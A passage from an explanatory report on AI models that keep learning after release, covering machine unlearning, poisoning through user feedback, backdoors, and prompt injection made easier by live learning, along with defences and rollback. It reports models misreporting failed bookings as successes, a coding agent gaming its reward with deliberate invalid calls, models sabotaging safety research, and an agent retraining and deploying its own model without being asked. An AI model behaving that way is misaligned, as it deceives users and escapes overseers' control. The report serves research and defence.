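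In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine a subject to a reserved set of weights during pretraining, then erased those weights. Relearning the subject took seven times as many steps as it did after the unlearning method RMU. The developer must label data about the subject before training, as with filtering, but can decide later whether to erase it. Using this method to delete a user's data would mean reserving some weights for each user, which is close to giving each user an adapter.

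### Long sequences of requests

Most experiments delete only one batch of data. With the 1,000 monthly requests in the earlier example, a product that updates every five hours would receive about seven requests per update. Shi and colleagues found that the methods they tested on MUSE could not handle successive requests, because each round of unlearning further damaged the model. Approximate unlearning also leaves some of the data behind each time, so a vendor may end up with a worse model that still holds traces of many users' deleted data.

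*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) shows that simple models whose training problem has a single best solution can delete up to about n / d^(1/4) training examples before losing accuracy on new data, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of parameters. Relying on differential privacy alone, without adjusting the model after deletion requests, can generally guarantee only about n / d^(1/2) deletions. For a model with 10,000 parameters and ten million training examples, these limits are one million and 100,000 deletions, ignoring constants. Both limits shrink as models grow, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

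In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid repeatedly damaging the main weights by training an adapter to handle the forgetting. They also keep successive deletion requests from interfering with one another. A detector compares each prompt with the deleted data and sets how strongly the adapter is applied. The main model is unchanged, so it stays as useful as before but still contains everything the users asked the company to delete.

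A regulator who receives only the final weights may not be able to tell what the company did. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training on different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove whether a record was used. The paper argues that auditors have to check the unlearning procedure instead. For a model with thousands of updates a year, that would require a reliable log of which users' data went into each update.

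### Removing information and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the disagreement over unlearning comes from using one word for two goals. One is to remove the influence of particular training data from the weights, and the other is to stop a system from producing particular outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

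Retraining a model without Anna's chats removes their influence, but the model may still name her employer if a colleague mentioned it or if the model can infer it from other facts. Someone can also paste Anna's details into a prompt and ask about them. Deleting named records therefore cannot guarantee that a system will never output the same information. Cooper and colleagues argue that policymakers should not expect such a guarantee, because models generalize beyond their training examples.

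Suppression keeps a model from outputting data but doesn't remove the data from the weights. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer." OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter like this takes effect within minutes and needs no retraining, but it blocks output about everyone who shares the name and doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights. RMU and similar methods change the model itself, but the relearning results suggest that they too mostly suppress data rather than remove it.

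Which goal matters depends on the harm. For a false claim about a person, the goal is to stop users from seeing it, and a good filter may be enough. For a password in shared weights, the best response is to change the password, since no deletion method can recall answers the model has already given. Removal matters more for a medical record, because the person cannot change it and a later update or a leaked checkpoint could expose what a filter had hidden.

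## Poisoning a model through ordinary use

Poisoning means supplying training data or feedback to change a model in a way the attacker wants. If a company trains only on data it buys or collects, an attacker has to tamper with its sources, for example by editing web pages that the company will later copy. If the company also trains on users' prompts and ratings, an attacker needs only an account, and the resulting change reaches everyone who uses the shared weights. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed language models, lists this as "feedback poisoning."

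The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but it did not publish how Tay learned. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning, so it is unclear whether anyone changed its weights. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a clearer case, in which people spoke to a chatbot in a toxic way and it picked up the behavior when its developers trained it on its own conversations.

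### Upvoting a false statement

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and IBM, tested an attack by chatbot users who can rate answers but not write them. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to produce a false statement some of the time, then upvotes the answers that contain it. When the company trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the same statement to people who never saw the attacker's prompts.

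The attack depends on the model producing the false statement only some of the time, because an attacker can't upvote a statement that never appears, and upvotes change little if it always appears. The researchers' prompts produced the false statement 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Most of the training experiments used Zephyr and 2,000 rated examples. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The main training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. For an upvoted answer, training tries to reduce this loss:

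loss = 1 − logistic(β × (r − z))

Here r is the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, z measures how far the model has moved overall, and β was 0.1. If z is 0 and training makes the answer ten times as probable, r is 2.3 and the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.44, whether or not the answer is true.

To find an upper bound, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which an ordinary user does not have. The attacker could pair a plain question with a false answer and mark it as good. After training, the model preferred the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a short general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%. This shows that preference tuning can teach facts as well as style.

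With prompts and ratings alone, the attack gave mixed results:

| What the attacker promoted | Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 5% | 51–65% |
| An invented animal | Open | not given | almost no effect |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news | Open | not given | almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | not given | 53% |
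| Insecure code | Open | not given | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions about the animal had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. At that level, the attack had made the model's answers unreliable but had not made it consistently choose the false one. On open questions, the model reverted to what it had learned before the attack in every run with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false statement in 16% of answers. A real attacker is unlikely to supply half of a popular product's feedback.

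The result for code is more worrying. The attacker promoted a setting that disables a check on a website's identity, and the model then used it in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already produce the insecure pattern, so training only had to make it more likely. In Cursor's loop, users reward an edit by keeping it, so an attacker could in principle reward insecure code by leaving it in a project. No published test shows whether this would work against Cursor's much larger batches.

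The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The effects were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls these comparable to the KTO results, but they are clearly smaller. All the training runs used small open models and feedback assembled by a program, without any safeguards that commercial vendors may apply.

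### Whether honest users dilute an attack

A few malicious ratings can influence a model even when they are mixed with many honest ones. In one test, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It covers backdoors, which let a model behave normally until the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500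 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference to the attack's success.

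If this result carried over to live learning, a large batch would offer little protection. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and their total of 420,000 tokens would be only 0.04% of a billion-token update. The result may not carry over, though, because the backdoors were simple and the attacker wrote whole documents, which a user who only rates answers cannot do. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

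The effect of another kind of poison does depend on its share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short, ordinary answers. They removed every answer that hinted at the subject and trained other models on the rest. Many of those models came to favor the subject too. Two datasets that were both 40% poisoned, one with 5,000 examples and the other with 10,000, had about the same effect.

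A reader's comment on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a LessWrong post, offers a plausible explanation. Clean data counteracts a general change in attitude because that change affects the model's answers on many subjects. It doesn't counteract a backdoor, which affects only inputs containing a trigger that never appears in clean data. By the same reasoning, honest users would protect a chatbot's general tone much better than its statements about an obscure company or software package, which they may never mention.

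### Poison in more than one round of training

A company that keeps training its model gives attackers repeated chances to add poisoned data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how these attempts combine. The researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that follows it, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests.

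In the first stage, changing 2% of the examples that taught refusal (90 of 4,500) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced compliance to nearly zero, so a safety test at that point would have found nothing. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data also failed by itself. But when the researchers poisoned both datasets, the backdoor returned. They conclude that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it, much as unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights.

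The review that describes the toxic chatbot also reports that RLHF is relatively robust, because an attacker has to poison at least 5% of its data. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that this robustness depends on what the model learned earlier. A company that tests each update separately could miss an attack spread over several updates.

Replacing human ratings with automatic checks, such as whether code runs, removes one way to poison a model but leaves others. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning only the training tasks, without changing the program that computed the rewards. A coding agent that learns from live use gets its tasks from its users, so a user could submit poisoned ones.

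### Live learning that makes an agent easier to hijack

An attacker may not need to influence training. In an indirect prompt injection, an agent reads a document, email or web page and follows instructions that a third party hid in it. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning from a well-meaning user makes an agent more likely to follow such instructions.

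The experiment used OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and sends messages, with a system that updates an adapter by reinforcement learning from conversations. During training, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it succeeded. A judge model gave each of the agent's turns a reward of +1, 0 or −1 based on what came next. In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary, but an attacker had added a similar task to the text. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task.

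The share of successful attacks, averaged over five tasks, rose by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents had learned to carry out written instructions without learning that the user's request made those instructions legitimate. In one case, an agent asked to summarize a Slack post also added an outsider to a confidential channel.

A second experiment tested a possible remedy on a system that stores lessons as written skills instead of changing the weights. Wang and colleagues added conversations in which the user praised the agent for not doing a task the user hadn't requested, and the attack success rate fell from 35.8% to 5.8%. Adding the same number of conversations without such a task had almost no effect. Marking outside text as untrusted, a standard defense, only roughly halved the attack success rate.

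If the weights were shared, attackers could benefit from habits that the product had learned from other people's ordinary requests.

### Using poison to extract other people's data

Poisoning can also help an attacker read what other users have written. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested this on small versions of GPT-2 trained on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. The text included a canary, a random six-digit number placed after a passage the attacker knew. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number without poisoning, and 230 after planting 64 pieces of text.

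The planted text trained the model to predict something other than the secret after the known passage. This made every possible secret improbable, so the small increase in probability from training on the real one was easier to detect. Planting copies of a guess would not help, because the model would then give that guess a higher probability whether or not it was right.

The 39-fold improvement needed favorable conditions. The attacker also chose the text before the secret and had trained other models for comparison, and the planted text made up about 0.3% of a very small dataset. When the attacker could not choose the preceding text, average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, which cuts the number of guesses to less than a third. In a separate test on image classifiers, planting eight images raised membership inference's detection rate for a particular training image from 7% to 59%, at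 a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that required less knowledge of the victim. The attacker planted a few dozen harmless-looking sentences with only a vague idea of what the private data would look like, then extracted sensitive details, such as credit card numbers, at least 10% of the time and up to 50% in some cases. The attack could work even if the model learned the planted sentences first and was trained on the secret during later fine-tuning. Someone could therefore use planted sentences to make a model that keeps learning memorize a card number that a stranger types weeks later. A filter that looks for personal data would find none in the planted sentences.

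Differential privacy protects against this use of poison because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one. If the guarantee covers everything a user contributes, planted text cannot push that user's privacy loss above the stated epsilon.

### Limits on accounts

Differential privacy gives much weaker protection against tampering, because an attacker can open many accounts. With an epsilon of 1 per user, and ignoring delta, one account can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.7. By group privacy, ten accounts can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose an updated model would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of recommending a malicious software package. One account could raise that to at most 2.7 in a million, but ten could raise it to as much as 2.2%.

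These are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve far less. To limit ten accounts acting together to a factor of 2.7, the developer would need an epsilon of 0.1 for each account, or 0.01 for 100 accounts. A smaller epsilon requires more noise, which would reduce what the model learns from everyone else.

A simple cap on contributions has the same weakness. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* supplied 200 rated examples. If each account could contribute only two per update, the attacker would need 100 accounts to supply them all in one update, which would cost $2,000 at $20 a month each. One account could also supply all 200 over 100 updates, which would take about three weeks if the model updated every five hours. Caps work better when accounts are hard to create, for example if the company learns only from verified business customers.

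Crowdsourced fact-checking has faced similar attacks for longer. In the systems studied in *Gaming Consensus* (2026), users rate explanatory notes, and an algorithm publishes the ones that people with different views find helpful. Fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the publication threshold. A company could give less weight to unreliable raters, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes. In simulations with 1,000 to 100,000 bad raters, the method scored their reliability at 0.46 to 0.63 on average, well below that of honest raters. The bad raters acted separately and voted at random, along party lines or always in favor. Someone who rated honestly for months before an attack would be harder to spot.

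Raters who aren't hostile can also distort a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the way ordinary RLHF combines preferences can reward people for misreporting them. For example, a user who wants slightly shorter answers may get closer to that by downvoting every long answer, however good.

### Filters and logs

The company can also try to remove poisoned data before training. Attacks like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* leave a trace in the prompt, which has to lead the model to the false statement. A filter could ignore ratings on answers whose content the user supplied, but it would also discard honest feedback on tasks such as editing and translation, where the user always supplies the content.

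Filters cannot detect some poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that inspect or alter the dataset, and none reliably stopped their attack. One defense used a language model given a full description of the attack, and another paraphrased every answer. The test was severe because the attacker controlled the text of the answers and usually the whole dataset. A user who can only prompt the model and rate its answers has much less opportunity to hide a signal.

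Attackers can also target safety filters that learn from users. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a filter block harmless questions on subjects they chose by poisoning 1% of its training data, which took only 18 submissions.

A provenance log records which accounts and sessions went into each update. It can help staff trace an attack, though not prevent one. If the model starts recommending an unknown software package, staff can look for accounts that mentioned it shortly before, and retrain without those accounts' data to see whether the behavior disappears. Auditors would also need the log to check deletions, but it is a record of what each user did, so the company has to decide how much of it to keep after a user asks for deletion.

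### Tests before release and rollback

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a targeted attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the model's general ability stayed almost the same while it learned to prefer insecure code. A test suite like Cursor's would catch this only if it included security checks on the kind of code the attack targets.

The test data also has to be out of the attacker's reach. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studied a system that learns written rules from feedback and keeps a new rule only if it improves results on a validation set. With clean validation data, the system repeatedly wrote the attacker's exact rule but never adopted it. When the attacker had also poisoned 5% of the validation data, the system adopted the rule. These were small experiments on text rules, but the same problem would arise for a company that approved new weights based on live users' ratings,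 because attackers could influence both what the model learns and whether the company releases it.

Developers can also examine the model for changes that nobody thought to test for. In *Phantom Transfer*, audits of the trained model sometimes detected the attack, though they worked less well when a trigger controlled the behavior. The methods that compare two checkpoints to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on could also help. If the comparison showed that an update made one little-known package name much more probable, developers would have a reason to investigate before releasing the update.

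If an attack gets through, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) recommends rollback points for an agent's written memory, along with checks on each new entry. For weights, rollback is more dependable than trying to remove the poison by training on clean data, since Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive such training and return.

The company first has to find a checkpoint from before the attack. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 versions in 30 days. If staff know what triggers the bad behavior, they could find the first affected version in about eight tests by checking the middle of the remaining range each time. The search could fail if later updates temporarily hid the behavior. If the attack used poisoned inputs that take effect only in combination, it might also have begun long before any test could detect it.

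Restoring the clean checkpoint discards everything the model has learned from honest users since that checkpoint was saved. The company can replay those users' data without the attacker's, but their sessions may reintroduce the poison, just as they may reintroduce deleted data.

Rollback also conflicts with deletion. The company can go back 30 days only if it keeps the old checkpoints, and these still reflect data that users have since asked it to delete. Restoring one would undo those deletions unless the company repeated them before putting the model back into service.

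## How learning from users can shift a model's values

Ordinary users can also change a model's behavior through their requests and approval, and an agent can learn bad habits from its own work. Value drift is a gradual change in what a model aims for, refuses or rewards as it keeps learning.

Most experiments measure something narrower than a model's values, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses, and that share can fall without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a search program to look for the best way to organize a coding agent's work, without changing the underlying model. The resulting workflow generated three solutions independently and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for risky coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step could pick a more detailed and more harmful solution over a harmless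 one.

Saying that a model's values have changed is a stronger claim. It would mean that the model now favors different outcomes in many situations, including ones unlike those it was trained on, and that these preferences show in its actions as well as its answers.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

New training can overwrite a model's safety training just as it can overwrite its abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

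Refusals may be especially fragile. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually refuses after beginning with "I can't" and complies after beginning with "Sure". Training on helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely, and this can carry over to harmful requests.

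Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues had measured the effect a year earlier in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then counted how often the models gave answers that a judge model rated as fully harmful:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
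|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 33.8% | 0.6% → 18.8% |

These were older models, and they were trained to imitate written answers. Reinforcement learning may do less damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning preserved their earlier abilities much better, though the paper did not focus on refusals. In the WildChat experiments, where a model learned from users' follow-up messages, benchmark scores also mostly held steady or rose, but those benchmarks measure ability and helpfulness.

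Live feedback could also weaken a model's refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal, for example by explaining that they test security for a living. Most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will learn to give way when someone objects, even if no attacker is manipulating the feedback. It will then also give way to the few users who are lying.

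Fewer refusals can also be an improvement, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer therefore needs to track refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. If only the mistaken refusals disappear, users have corrected the model's judgment, and its values may be intact.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. It believes the update's changes together weakened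 the main signal that had limited flattery.

A small change in the weight given to user approval can be enough to shift a model's values. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 1.14 to 1.10, so training starts to favor flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

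The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded, so it could not easily show that they were misleading. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

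User ratings probably contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI's account does not isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

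In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to isolate the effect of ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again, much as a live system would.

In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error message that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making the trip. In another scenario, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's safety training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including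 one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from details of their background and encouraged only them. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The resulting behavior resembles a backdoor, though nobody deliberately planted it. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

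Williams and colleagues used language models as simulated users and chose scenarios where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. They acknowledge that one of their setups was unrealistic. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, found a milder form of the same problem with human evaluators. After training on human approval, models were no better at answering difficult questions, but people working under time limits accepted wrong answers more often. The rate of wrongly accepted answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming problems.

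It is harder to tell whether the models in the simulations had acquired manipulative values. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It may have kept the aim of helping but lost the ability to judge what helps, or it may have learned to make excuses for whatever training had rewarded. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

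### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's live training of Composer went wrong in a different way. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in the way Cursor's software turned users' reactions into rewards. These flaws were a bigger problem than the reactions themselves.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never produced a negative reward.

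Discarding examples of a behavior during training can make that behavior more common. Suppose that a model's genuine attempts at a certain kind of task fail 80% of the time, that the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and that examples with broken tool calls are discarded. The average reward for genuine attempts is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so in a simple form of reinforcement learning the updates make them less likely. The probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

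The other flaw concerned edits. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. If users accept an edit with probability p, and the rewards are again +1 and −1, the edit's expected reward is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a question scores zero, so asking is the better choice for any edit that is more likely than not to be rejected. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to keep asking never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

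The scoring rules explain both of Composer's behaviors, which might seem lazy or timid in a person. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that Composer had become evasive in other kinds of work.

### When bad behavior spreads beyond the training task

Other experiments suggest that narrow training can have much broader effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI control of humanity, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

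The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. From the original examples, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, as well as how to write the code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger, and the model's wider misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger.

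Those examples were designed to be bad. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is closer to what happened to Composer, because the model in the study learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

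Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims. This is better evidence of a change in values than a lower refusal rate, because the effects of learning to cheat spread to unfamiliar situations and changed what the model did.

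The researchers in the same study prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the spread depended on whether the training presented the behavior as a betrayal. This is some reason to think Composer's tricks would spread less than outright deception. Jackson and colleagues do not mention testing for this.

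The effects of narrow training do not always spread like this. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, a LessWrong post, describes models fine-tuned to claim to be artificial general intelligence. It concludes that this training produced broad shifts in behavior, but on two open models the difference from a control was small and within the error bars. The damage can also be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior in a model that narrow training had misaligned.

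### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also drift without human feedback. Shao and colleagues call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended harm. They tested both models that change their own weights and agents that change only their notes, tools or workflow.

Absolute-Zero, one of the systems that change their weights, uses a single model that alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues tested versions based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on planning tasks it created. All the models became less safe on the tests used, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually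 throughout.

A third system learned to operate a computer by practicing tasks it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

These results support the idea that gaining skill can make a model less cautious, but they provide little evidence of how fast a commercial model would change. Several of the Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which normally have little safety training to lose. The experiments also involved no users, and the models trained on a narrow range of code or computer tasks, whereas a live product receives a wide mixture of requests.

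The study's most striking result came from an agent's written notes, not from changes to its weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from its past work and read them before each new task. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

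In another test without weight updates, a customer service agent behaved safely for 50 simulated interactions. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. By the 60th interaction, it was behaving much less safely. A single success can have a large effect on an agent that consults its past cases, whereas a large training batch would average that success with many others.

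### A coding agent that retrained its own model

Companies normally decide when to train a model, but *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that decided to train one without being asked. The agent and the application it maintained ran on the same open model. The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp," a query language invented for the experiment. Since no model had been trained on kelp before, the application initially got 0% of the held-out test queries right.

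Irregular told an agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version. It identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the deployed model with the new version, although the instructions had not mentioned training or deployment. Because the application and the agent ran on the same weights, the agent had also changed the model that would power later copies of itself.

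Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

In further tests of such updates, a retrained model learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. Retraining also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that shared the model. A maintenance agent can therefore write private data into the weights without anyone deciding to train on it, and this would not appear in a log of scheduled training runs.

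The experiment shows that this can happen, but the setting made it fairly easy. Fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and Irregular had made all the necessary tools available to the agent. The agent's choice does not show that it wanted to change itself or preserve its values. A company could prevent a repeat by requiring separate approval before an agent trains a model and before it deploys one.

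*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) examines a more direct form of self-modification, in which a model edits its own weights. Some of its tests have the model repair a damaged copy of itself.

### Why safety evaluations expire

An evaluation describes the weights that the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if those weights keep changing, users soon interact with a model that nobody has evaluated. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that passes every test before release. Over the next six months, the assistant learns hacking techniques from security researchers, becomes less likely to refuse requests, and perhaps starts to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. By then, none of the original findings would be reliable.

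Repeated testing may not fully solve this. If evaluators query the live system, their sessions can become training data, and the model may learn to do well on tests instead of becoming safer. A developer could avoid that by testing a separate copy and keeping the results out of the training data.

The argument applies only partly to Composer, because every checkpoint has to pass Cursor's own tests before release. It does apply to slower tests, since the model can be replaced before they finish. If an outside team needed two weeks to look for dangerous behavior, Cursor could release 67 new versions in that time, at one every five hours (14 × 24 / 5). The team's report would then describe a model no longer in use.

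How much this matters depends on how much the model has changed, and the Initiative offers scenarios rather than measurements. An old evaluation can remain a good guide if later updates are small and mostly affect coding style. But developers cannot assume it will, because fine-tuning evidence shows that harmless training data can also change safety behavior.

### Checking each update for drift

Automatic tests on every checkpoint can miss a slow decline if they compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose a model refuses about 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests per version, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about one point, so each drop would be too small to detect. After 30 days and 144 updates, the refusal rate would have fallen by 14.4 points. Comparing every checkpoint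 with a fixed, thoroughly evaluated version would reveal the trend.

The Initiative also suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model has moved too far from the one that passed. One way to measure the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a set of prompts:

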